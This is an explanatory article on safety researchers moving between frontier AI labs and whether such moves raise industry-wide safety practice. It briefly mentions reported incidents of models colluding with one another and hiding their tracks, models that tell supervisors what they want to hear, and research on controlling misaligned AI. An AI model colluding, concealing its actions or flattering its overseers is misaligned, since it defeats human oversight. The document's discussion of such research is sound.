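# How staff moves between AI labs spread safety practices and safety culture

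## What a safety researcher can carry to a new lab, and who has moved

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the few frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. All three employ safety researchers. Much of these researchers' work is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The labs also hire from one another. A safety researcher who changes employer may bring tests, training methods and work habits, as well as knowledge that helps the new employer build more powerful models. It is unclear how much of this transfers between labs and whether it makes the industry safer.

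Jan Leike's move is the best-known example. In May 2024 he resigned from OpenAI, where he had been head of alignment, superalignment lead and an executive, according to his farewell post, reproduced in Mathew's *OpenAI leader resigns, accuses company of putting ‘shiny products’ above safety*. "Superalignment" was OpenAI's word for the effort to control AI systems more capable than people, and Leike ran that team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, who resigned the same week. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership over the company's priorities until they reached a breaking point, and Fortune (2024) quoted his charge that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

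By the end of the month he was at Anthropic. He announced that he would "continue the superalignment mission" there with a new team working on three topics. In scalable oversight, people, often aided by AI, supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. Weak-to-strong generalization means training a stronger model under the guidance of a weaker one. Automated alignment research means getting AI systems to do some of the alignment work. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, thought the job sounded almost identical to his old one.

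Anthropic already had people working on scalable oversight when Leike joined. They were to report to him, and he was to report to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. Neowin took these reporting lines from TechCrunch, which had them from one unnamed source. If this is right, Leike brought his research programme to a lab where he had the authority to direct researchers who already knew the subject.

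### Methods, routines and norms

Leike could carry several quite different things from one employer to the other, and they do not travel equally well.

Methods are the easiest thing to take to a new lab, because researchers can write them down. OpenAI published its weak-to-strong experiment in 2023, with Leike as a co-author. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers used a model the size of GPT-2, a small and outdated system, to supervise the training of GPT-4, aiming to make GPT-4 answer questions honestly. The small model stands in for a human supervisor, and the large one for a future system more capable than its supervisors. Anthropic had published work on the same general problem in 2022, using "sandwiching" experiments, which involve a novice, an AI system and an expert. The novice gives the feedback that trains the system. The expert then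 checks whether the system has learned the task or has only learned to tell the novice what the novice wants to hear.

Both experiments were therefore published before Leike changed jobs, and a lab with suitable models could have repeated either one without hiring anybody. In this area, a newcomer can add what never reached the paper, such as the variants that failed, the results that nobody wrote up, and a sense of which idea is worth the next six months of work.

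Routines are harder to move. A routine is how a lab does its safety work from week to week, including who tests a model before release, what result counts as a failure, and how the person who writes the safety report gets figures from the team that trained the model. Some of this is written down. The rest is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and passes mainly by working alongside someone who has it. Andrea Vallone, who followed Leike from OpenAI to Anthropic in January 2026, had spent a year on how a chatbot should respond to a user who shows signs of emotional dependence or mental distress. She described it as a question with "almost no established precedents", in a post that techyes quotes in its copy of an article from The Verge. She had also helped to develop the training process behind rule-based rewards, a technique in which one model grades answers against written rules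 and the grades guide the training of another model. Anyone can read about that technique, but a team that has done this work for a year knows things that its papers leave out, such as how to choose the rules for a distressed seventeen-year-old, how to word them so that the grader applies them sensibly, and what to do with borderline answers.

Norms are the hardest thing to carry because they have to be shared by a group. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's staff got nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. A tester who left OpenAI that summer could have taken knowledge of every test to a new employer, but not the time allowed for testing, which depends on what managers and colleagues expect to happen when a test is unfinished at the launch date. Leike's complaint was about norms of this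 kind rather than a lack of methods, since he had been in charge of developing many of OpenAI's methods himself. He held the same convictions at OpenAI that he later took to Anthropic, so any difference between the two labs lay in the people around him.

A *safety practice* is a repeatable way of working meant to reduce harm from AI systems, such as a test before release or a training method. A *safety culture* is the shared norms and habits that determine how an organisation's members treat risk when safety conflicts with other aims.

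The *safety floor* is the level of safety practice at the least careful frontier lab. It can stay the same while the industry average rises, as when the most careful lab adopts a better pre-release test. The floor matters because a single careless release might do harm that no amount of care at the other labs would undo. Whether a researcher could raise the floor by changing labs depends on which lab they join.

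*Capability diffusion* is the spread between labs of knowledge that makes AI systems more powerful. The term is relevant here because safety researchers at a frontier lab work on frontier models and learn how their employer builds them, whether or not that is part of the job.

### What "safety culture" means

Leike used the phrase "safety culture" without defining it, as most people in the AI industry do. Wasil and colleagues take the nuclear industry's definition from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear matters. The IAEA defines a strong safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics, attitudes, and behaviors in individuals, organizations and institutions" through which protection and safety issues come first and get "the attention warranted by their significance".

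The IAEA also has a procedure for judging whether a plant has such a culture. Teams of international experts visit the site, watch how staff carry out operating procedures, read documents, conduct interviews and surveys, and review the organisation's past decisions. They look at the leadership's commitment to safety, training, the channels for reporting a risk, whether employees understand the risks, and how much money and staff safety receives. Wasil and colleagues suggest that regulators could ask AI developers for similar evidence, or for a good enough score from independent assessors. Leike's remark about "shiny products" comes from a well-placed witness and would count in such an assessment as one interview among many.

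The IAEA's wording places safety culture in organisations and institutions as well as in individuals, which complicates the idea that a person can carry a culture to a new lab. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) go much further in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They study disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger for lessons about AI, and they warn against treating safety culture as a component that a company can install. Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they write that engineers tend to think of culture as something like an operating system. In their view, culture only determines which safety actions people find available, intelligible and legitimate. Somebody still has to take the action, and the organisation has to let it stand. For example, a good culture permits a junior pilot to override a senior one, but whether the override holds depends on whether the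 organisation decided beforehand to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

Before the Challenger disaster, a few engineers warned repeatedly that launching in cold weather, outside the temperatures for which the rockets were designed, raised the risk of failure. They had the knowledge, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from changing the decision. Kroll and colleagues cite this case, along with experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect on a group. They conclude that a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some real influence over the outcome. A safety researcher cannot bring these to a new lab, because they depend on the employer.

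The same paper accepts that organisations can cultivate safety norms through training, policies, structures and incentives, and that some kinds of team training improve safety substantially when they help people get past hierarchy and rigid roles. Its objection is to the belief that such measures have predictable effects wherever a manager introduces them. The argument is also by analogy, since the evidence comes from nuclear power, spaceflight, aviation and banking, and none of it concerns people who changed jobs between AI labs.

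A lab may not have a single culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, credits Anthropic with considerable effort on its safety culture and finds the results most visible among its technical staff. But he has also met people there who do not share that culture and who assume that Anthropic will muddle through because it is more carefully run than its rivals. These are one commentator's impressions from conversations, though they fit what anyone who has worked in a large organisation would expect. If they are right, two people leaving Anthropic could take quite different norms with them.

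### Moves between labs, 2020 to 2026

In the earliest large move, Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and launched Anthropic in 2021. According to The Decoder, Amodei had been OpenAI's head of safety, and his sister and cofounder Daniela Amodei had led safety and policy there from May to December 2020. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, also made the move. The usual explanation, a version of which Lazzaro gives, is that they objected to OpenAI's commercial turn after Microsoft invested in 2019.

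In an online discussion titled *Anthropic's founding team consists of, specifically, people who formerly led safety and policy efforts at OpenAI*, one contributor called the story of a dispute over safety hearsay and did not think anyone had publicly shared anything about it. The discussion also includes the objection that Dario Amodei had also led OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, two milestones in the capability of language models. Both descriptions of his old job are accurate, so the founders could take with them OpenAI's approach to safety and its experience of building large models.

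Departures then slowed until 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, quit in April. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that his worries about the company's culture began before November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. He said the removal of three safety-minded directors that followed "sort of sealed the deal". Sutskever left in May and founded his own company, and Leike went to Anthropic.

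John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, followed Leike to Anthropic in August. He wanted to deepen his focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He wrote that he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI" and that the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. He and Leike moved within three months of each other but gave opposite accounts of OpenAI.

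*OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Schulman had left Anthropic after five months to join the new company of Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The company was later known as Thinking Machines Lab. The report relied on two anonymous sources, and neither his reasons nor his new role were clear. Lists of safety researchers who went from OpenAI to Anthropic often include Schulman, and rightly, but he had less than half a year to establish any practices he brought with him. He could then take anything he learned at Anthropic to a third company, within the limits of his contract.

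Goldman's article of August 2024 names seven more people who had left OpenAI's work on the long-term risks of AI: Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. She does not say where they went, so the list shows that OpenAI lost them but not that another lab gained them. Anyone who went to a university or a start-up, or took time off, would have brought nothing to a rival lab. She also does not give their individual reasons for leaving. Kokotajlo thought that people were "individually giving up", though he could not speak for all of them.

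Not all former OpenAI staff who joined Anthropic came from safety research. Durk Kingma, an OpenAI cofounder who joined in October 2024, had a background in capability research. According to OODA Loop (2024), he led OpenAI's algorithms team, then moved to Google in 2018 to work on models that generate text, images and video.

Some safety staff come to the labs from outside the industry. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, for Anthropic at the end of October 2025. At Open Philanthropy he had led a team that investigated how much might be at stake in powerful AI. He writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that his new job is to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, and the written constitution that describes it. He had never worked under a rival lab's routines, so he could not bring them to Anthropic.

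Vallone moved next, in January 2026. In three years at OpenAI, she had founded its "model policy" research team and contributed to GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* places her last year's work in the context of US Senate hearings and lawsuits from families of people who had taken their own lives after conversations with chatbots. At Anthropic she has a broader role on the alignment team, which tries to understand the largest risks from AI models and how to address them. She reports to Leike, another former OpenAI safety lead. In her public remarks quoted in the press, she described the problem she had worked on and did not complain about OpenAI.

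A few weeks later a safety researcher moved the other way. On 3 February 2026 Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro, from an AI safety team at Anthropic, would become OpenAI's head of preparedness. *OpenAI poached its new safety executive from Anthropic* (techyes) describes his old job as a safety role focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most kinds of work. OpenAI had advertised the post in December with a base salary of up to $555,000. According to the summary of the advertisement in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026), the head of preparedness is responsible for the safe development and deployment of the company's systems and for preparing for the risks they pose.

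Altman called Dylan Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" and said they would make changes across the whole company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro wrote of risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm", and said there was a lot of work to do and not much time to do it. These concerns explain why he thought the job was important but not why he left Anthropic, which he did not criticize in the announcement.

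Unlike Leike, Scandinaro took over a frontier safety framework that other people had designed. Such a framework is a lab's published policy tying dangerous capability levels to required safeguards. An early version of OpenAI's framework, as Wasil and colleagues describe it, let safety researchers fast-track information to the leadership if a severe risk was developing quickly. Scandinaro had to fit anything he brought from Anthropic into the existing framework or persuade OpenAI to rebuild it.

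Google DeepMind has also recruited from OpenAI. Barret Zoph, a cofounder of Thinking Machines Lab who had briefly returned to OpenAI, announced in August 2026 that he would join Google DeepMind as vice president of research. CNA's *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* adds that he had earlier spent six years at Google. His new post is in research, not safety, but he has held senior posts at three AI companies in about a year and has seen how each of them works.

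### Moves out of the labs

Some researchers leave the frontier labs for organisations that examine them. Miles Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI, where he led a team studying how the company and society should prepare for AGI. He left in October 2024 for independent policy work, saying that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish and that warnings about AI's dangers sounded like hype when they came from inside the industry. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models. Meyer reports that Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

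The clearest recent case is Josh Engels, who left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team in August 2026 for METR, a nonprofit that independently tests AI labs' models or safety measures. According to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026), he left because he saw a "terrifying chance" of immense harm from AI within five years. He had enjoyed the work at DeepMind and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. At METR he planned to study where misalignment arises in training, whether current safeguards are sufficient, and whether the field is on course to solve alignment. Raj, in *Google DeepMind researcher quits, says AI may cause 'immense harm'*, adds that recent incidents had increased Engels's worries, including some in which models colluded with each other and hid their tracks.

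METR itself grew out of earlier departures. Paul Christiano, who had led work on the alignment of language models at OpenAI, left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, built up the centre's evaluations project, which later became METR. In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving did safety research at OpenAI and then at DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. People in such posts can recommend the same test to several labs at once, but as outsiders they lack the daily contact with lab staff that passes on tacit knowledge.

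Some people leave without knowing where they will go next. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger of human extinction. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for its major launches, resigned the following month with an essay in which he blamed the industry's culture more than any particular rule.

### Whom the news leaves out

Almost everything known about these moves comes from news reports and the posts reporters drew on, and both favour people who are famous or aggrieved. Reporters learn of a move when the person or a chief executive announces it, or when a colleague leaks it. Coxon's post went viral, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days after it. In February of the same year, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) had covered a week in which safety researchers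 at OpenAI and Anthropic quit in public. An engineer who maintains the test suite at one lab and takes the same job at another will get no article, but may do more to spread routines than a departing head of department.

The reasons people leave are distorted more than the names of who left. People who leave content tend to write only a few lines of thanks, so the long accounts come mostly from people who leave angry. When someone leaves without stating a grievance, reporters sometimes suggest one. Schulman explained that he was not leaving for lack of support. Two months later, Meyer wrote that many of OpenAI's departures that year were "explicitly or likely related" to the company's shifting stance on safety, and named Schulman as someone who had left to focus on safe AI. Meyer also wondered whether Brundage had left because he had lost part of his team to a new chief economist, a motive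 that Brundage's own post did not mention. *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, lists Vallone among people who had recently left OpenAI, then attributes "several" of the departures to disputes over resources. A hasty reader will conclude that hers was one of them, and it may have been, but the article does not establish it.

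OpenAI had its employees sign strict non-disparagement agreements, which became a scandal in May 2024, and those who signed may have had complaints that never reached the press. A polite farewell is therefore weak evidence that someone left content, and an angry one is little guide to what quieter colleagues thought.

The named moves also leave out people who stayed. Kokotajlo said that he still had friends working on AGI safety at OpenAI, and that some members of the dissolved superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could continue similar work. Offers that researchers decline don't usually become public, and the two that Engels declined are known only because he mentioned them. The named moves also cluster on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose rivalry is newsworthy, and they support no conclusion about safety hiring at Meta or xAI.

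## The view that staff moves raise the safety floor

The optimistic view of these moves starts from the fact that two labs can know the same thing. If Anthropic has a good test for dangerous behaviour and OpenAI hires someone who has run it, Anthropic still has the test and OpenAI can now run it too. With enough moves like this, practice would improve across the industry, including at the labs that began with the least of it. The argument has four premises:

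1. Some of what a lab knows about safety is tacit, so rivals cannot get it from the lab's papers.
2. A researcher who changes employer brings this knowledge along.
3. The new employer lets the researcher use it.
4. The old employer keeps most of what it had, because the knowledge is copied and not used up.

If all four hold, the industry has more usable safety knowledge after a move than before it.

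### Know-how that papers leave out

Developers shape a model's behaviour mostly in post-training, the stage after its main training. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive called the manner and personality of models "more an art than it is a science". He gave the example of developers who penalise long answers because a model is too wordy. If they do this crudely, the model starts to leave out parts of the programs it writes and inserts a note that the rest of the code goes here. Someone who has watched this happen is more likely to look for it next time than someone who has only read about length penalties.

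The obvious objection is that labs deliberately publish much of their safety work. Dario Amodei of Anthropic advocates a "race to the top", in which companies compete to build safer systems, and Fortune (2025) notes that he shares Anthropic's safety research openly. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said that Anthropic had published all its work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, so that others could benefit. He added that other companies adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic releasing its frontier safety framework, the responsible scaling policy. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics* (2026), doubts that such similarities prove Anthropic's influence, since shared regulatory pressure could also explain them. Neither explanation requires staff to move between labs.

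Still, a lab cannot learn from a published framework how to build a test that catches the danger described there, or how to interpret an ambiguous result. Amodei's own remarks to Fridman support this point. He said that even great discoveries almost always come down to details, often very boring ones. He could not say whether Anthropic's software tools were better than other companies', because he had not been inside those companies recently. So a recruit from a rival lab can probably tell him something new about how it works.

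The recruit may not be able to bring all of this knowledge. Amodei also said that a surprising amount of the difficulty in building models is software engineering, and a departing researcher leaves the old lab's software behind. Some knowledge also fits one model better than another. At Anthropic, data on which answers people prefer works somewhat less well when the company reuses it on a newer model. A researcher's feel for one lab's models may lose more of its value than that at a rival lab. A sense of what goes wrong and where to look for it probably transfers best.

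### A job and the authority to use it

A lab can hire a safety researcher and then ignore her advice. Leike's time at OpenAI shows this risk, although he was not a newcomer. The company had presented his superalignment team as vital, but Lazzaro reports that OpenAI never gave it the resources it had promised. OpenAI disbanded the team after less than a year.

The authority a lab promises a recruit can also change after he arrives. When Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in February 2026, he took over a job with a broad remit. Five months later, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The merger could have strengthened the safety staff by bringing them closer to the people who train the models, or weakened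 them by putting both groups under one manager with other goals.

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* is much more pessimistic about the employer's power. It argues that managers can order safety staff to do research they never signed up for, and that staff must comply or risk being fired. Even seniority at a lab with a reputation for caution may not solve this problem. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote on leaving that he had often seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions" (quoted in City AM's *Should we be worried that AI's referees are leaving the pitch?*, 2026). The remark is general, and he may have meant himself as well as the company.

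The reply is that labs have commercial reasons to use the safety staff they hire. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Tang that Anthropic's attention to guardrails had helped it win business customers. A lab that wants the same customers has reason to let a recruit from Anthropic improve its guardrails. This incentive is strongest for problems customers notice, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions. It gives a lab much less reason to let the recruit delay a launch over a danger no customer has encountered yet.

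Movers or their employers could settle the matter directly by saying what a hire changed, but almost none have. Altman promised changes across OpenAI when he announced Scandinaro's appointment, before there was anything to report. Leike announced the topics his new team would study, and the coverage of Vallone's move described her past work, her new team and her manager. None of this identifies a test the new lab added, a launch it delayed or a rule it rewrote because the newcomer asked.

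Amodei's account of Anthropic's early years comes closest to such a statement. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back its first Claude model for about six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He said the delay probably had real commercial costs but "set the culture of the company". Amodei is a chief executive praising his own firm, and his example is a poor guide to what an ordinary hire can do. The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic ran the new company and needed nobody's permission to delay a launch.

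The lack of public accounts of new hires improving safety tests is weak evidence that hires change nothing, because both sides have reasons not to talk. A lab that credits a new hire with a better test admits that its old test was worse, and a hire who describes what she brought gives her former employer a reason to ask whether she was allowed to bring it.

### What the old lab keeps

When a researcher leaves a lab, the code, documents and colleagues stay, so the lab can keep doing most of what it did before. This makes the move look like a gain for the industry as a whole.

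This premise is in tension with the claim that the knowledge is tacit. The old lab keeps a method that is fully written down, but a rival may need only the document to copy it. If only one researcher knows the method, a rival has to hire her to get it, and the old lab loses it when she leaves. Moves add most to the industry's knowledge when the know-how is not fully written down, several people at the old lab share it, and nobody outside has it. If one member of a ten-person team leaves, the other nine can train a replacement. The old lab keeps much less of the knowledge when the team's leaders leave and it disbands the team, as happened with superalignment.

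Even if a researcher's move copies her knowledge to the new lab without removing it from the old one, the old lab still loses her working hours and her voice in meetings.

### A few committed people at a careless lab

So far the argument assumes an employer that is willing to learn. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies ways to control AI systems even if they are misaligned, considers a worse case. He imagines a company that says it cares about the dangers of AI but does not take misalignment seriously, and that employs about ten people who do.

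These ten have little influence in the company. Shlegeris assumes that the company, like many start-ups, lets people do whatever they are willing to do themselves, so the ten can put safety measures in place as long as the company finds it easier to tolerate them than to fire them. Their measures must use few resources, and he sometimes imagines the group with 3% of the company's computing power. The measures must also demand almost nothing of colleagues, who will undo a change that makes their own work harder. The methods can be complicated if only the team has to deal with the complexity. He thinks that "ten is much better than zero" and that ten thoughtful people could reduce the company's risk substantially on these terms.

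In comments on the essay, Rohin, who drew on experience at Google, objected that there are "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody's work harder, because production systems are complex and even asking another team for information takes up that team's time. He later said that reviewing what AI systems had done inside the company was probably an exception, if it happened afterward and nobody had to wait for approval. He also thought 3% of the computing power was far too generous. Ten people among a thousand researchers would start from 1%, and he expected the company to give them less, perhaps 0.3%, because it valued their work less. But he thought they could do useful safety work even with that. His main disagreement with Shlegeris was therefore over whether the rest of the company would tolerate the measures.

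Rohin also asked why anyone should expect the ten to be well chosen, since ten random safety researchers would probably achieve little. One commenter conceded in reply that some of the ten would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which are unusual among AI safety people. Another commenter feared that companies would learn to see such people as troublemakers and stop hiring them.

The scenario is imaginary, and nobody in the exchange points to a lab where ten people have done this. But the reasoning implies that a lab's first few safety staff matter far more than the next few. A reply in the same discussion, apparently by Shlegeris, draws this conclusion. He usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where one more person adds much less because many people there will already try to put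 reasonable measures in place.

### The threat of leaving

The freedom to leave can also give researchers influence over their employer. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a declining organisation: leaving it (exit) and objecting from within (voice). An employer that expects people to leave has a reason to listen to their objections. The threat of leaving can work even if nobody resigns or takes knowledge to another lab.

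The 2024 evidence for this consists mostly of Leike's move and reactions to it. Lazzaro wrote that labs had previously competed for staff with chips and with pay packages that reportedly reached $10 million. She took Leike's move as a sign that a lab's safety record might become increasingly important in that competition, and she named Anthropic as the main beneficiary so far. She also thought that engineers outside safety research might avoid a reckless company for fear of being blamed for what it built. This is a reasonable reading of a few resignations, but it does not show that any lab changed its practices to keep staff.

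By late 2026 the claim had become bolder. Rob Wiblin (2026) argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that public criticism of AI companies has achieved a remarkable amount for little effort. He says this is because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies are scared their staff will "conclude that they're the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is campaigning for more such pressure. He describes how Anthropic promised to rewrite part of a draft federal AI bill after fierce criticism online, though he thought the promised changes were inadequate. It is unclear from this case whether fear of losing staff played any part.

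Some researchers stay at a lab only on certain conditions. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026). He said this in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which acknowledges that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented. Managers have most reason to worry that people like Nanda will leave, but he may not be typical of the thousands who work at the labs.

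Exits from the industry matter here too. Alberto complains in *The Singularity Paradox* (2026) that the news covers moves between labs and overlooks the many people who quit AI altogether. Their old employers still have to replace them. Robert O'Callahan, whose team at Google DeepMind was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, resigned because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. thezvi mentions his case in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (2026) and adds that labs discourage their staff from talking about extinction, so the most worried feel they have to resign to speak.

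There are three good reasons to doubt that the threat makes labs safer. The first is that a lab may only need to look careful. *Why I think it's net harmful* argues that a serious image helps labs recruit idealistic researchers who then work on capabilities. Current staff are harder to fool than applicants, so a threat from them should do more to hold a lab to its promises.

Ambitious researchers may also leave a lab for being too cautious. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), points out that rivals can use each week a company holds back to release a better model and win over "the best researchers", along with customers and investors. A lab that would lose safety staff by hurrying could therefore also lose model builders by waiting, so the risk of losing staff gives it no clear reason to wait.

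Finally, employers can fire people first. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in simultaneous meetings in the autumn of 2026. Wiblin found that the stated reasons were weak and differed for each researcher. OpenAI later referred to a larger breach of trust but didn't specify it. Wiblin also cites Wall Street Journal reporting that traced the firings to a leak investigation. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, it accepted the damage to its reputation among safety researchers.

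Relying on the threat of leaving also conflicts with the argument about small groups. A threat works only if people sometimes carry it out, and the people most likely to leave a careless lab are the ten Shlegeris wants there.

### Why the direction of a move matters

To see what this conflict means for the safety floor, suppose three labs score 8, 6 and 3 out of 10 for safety practice, and one researcher changes jobs.

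| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Average | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any move | 8 | 6 | 3 | 5.67 | 3 |
| A to C | 7.8 | 6 | 4 | 5.93 | 4 |
| A to B | 7.8 | 6.5 | 3 | 5.77 | 3 |
| C to A | 8.5 | 6 | 2.6 | 5.70 | 2.6 |

When the researcher moves from Lab A to Lab C, Lab A loses only 0.2 points, because her colleagues know most of what she knows. Lab C gains a full point, because it had hardly anyone with her knowledge. Both the average and the floor rise, as the optimistic view predicts. But if Lab C gives her a title but no influence over its decisions, it stays at 3, Lab A still loses 0.2, and the average falls to 5.6.

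The move from Lab A to Lab B satisfies all four premises but doesn't raise the floor, because Lab C is no better than before. The move from Lab C to Lab A improves the best lab and slightly raises the average, but it makes the least careful lab worse. Someone who judged the industry by its best lab or its average would call the second move progress.

One objection is that the floor may matter less than the share of resources held by careful labs. In an interview with Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, describes a future in which humanity muddles through even though only some companies adopt good safety measures. He thinks that having "90% of resources on the side of good" has usually been enough in the past, and that several responsible companies could use their AI systems to detect and counter rogue ones. If so, a move from Lab C to Lab A might help, provided that Lab A controls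 far more computing power. His argument depends on the careful labs being able to respond before a failure at the careless one does irreversible harm. If they can't, Lab C's score matters most, however small its share of the industry.

The case that staff moves raise the safety floor therefore depends on which lab people join. It is strongest when safety researchers join the least careful lab and have real authority there, but people who care about safety have many reasons to avoid that lab. The best-known moves give the case little support. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reports that several former OpenAI staff had already joined Anthropic by July 2026, and Scandinaro had moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. If some third company has the weakest safety practice, none of these moves raised the floor directly.

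## The view that moves gather safety staff in one lab and weaken the others

An unhappy safety researcher will usually look for a job at a lab that takes safety more seriously. If many people do this, safety staff gather at the most careful lab, and the labs they leave have fewer people to do safety work or to object when managers cut it short. On this pessimistic view, most movers take their know-how to the lab that needs it least.

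### Why the most worried people leave first

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which is mainly about customers, gives a reason to expect this pattern. When a product gets worse, the customers who care most about quality notice first. They would complain most persistently if they had no alternative, but if a better product is on sale they switch to it, and the firm loses its most useful critics just as it starts to need them. The customers who remain mind less and complain less. One of Hirschman's examples was state schools. When a school declines, the parents most concerned about education are often the first to pay for a private one, so the school loses the parents who would have fought to improve it.

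At an AI lab, this process could reinforce itself. Suppose a lab with 30 safety researchers halves its testing time, and the six who object most strongly resign. The 24 who stay are less worried on average, so the lab's norms shift even if nobody changes their mind. The next cut then meets less resistance, and it gives the most worried of the 24 a reason to leave too.

A firm that loses customers also loses revenue, which alerts it to a problem, but a lab that loses safety researchers saves their salaries and so gets no such financial warning. Hirschman thought that a badly run organisation might even be glad to see its most demanding customers go, and a manager who is tired of arguing about tests may likewise be glad when the researchers who run them leave.

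Loyalty slows this down, because people who are attached to an organisation put off leaving and argue for longer. Someone who resigns from an AI lab also has a reason to go on objecting, because its models can still affect them. Goldman reports that Kokotajlo and a former colleague, William Saunders, wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models. They told him that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith". According to Barrett, Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 with an essay in The New York Times opposing the company's reported interest in putting advertising into ChatGPT. Former staff can reach legislators and the public, but they no longer see the lab's new test results or take part in the meetings that set launch dates.

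### OpenAI after its safety departures

OpenAI has had more public safety departures than any other lab, so it is the best place to look for this pattern. Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by August 2024, a loss of nearly half. He had resigned in April, so he presumably learned of later departures from former colleagues. In the statement Goldman quotes, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and did not give a different count.

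Kokotajlo's account of OpenAI partly fits Hirschman's argument. He said that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives. If so, each resignation by a worried researcher makes the remaining worried researchers' views seem a little less reasonable. But he also described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what could appear. These pressures seem more like a cause of the departures than a result. Objecting could already bring a rebuke before safety staff began to leave in large numbers. Fortune (2024) reports that, before the board crisis of November 2023, Altman rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-authoring a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI.

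The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team shows more clearly that a lab can lose internal accountability along with its senior people. OpenAI announced the team in 2023 and promised to use 20% of its computing power on safety research, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* When OpenAI dissolved the team, some members stayed and the company kept part of the know-how, but it no longer had a team that could hold it to that promise.

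OpenAI later created other safety posts and teams, and lost people from those too. Candela, an earlier head of preparedness, gave up the post and became what he called an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare. The newsletter Obsolete reported that OpenAI had meanwhile put all its safety governance under a committee chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. She left in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team, which it describes as the apparent successor to Superalignment, in February 2026 and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. He resigned in July.

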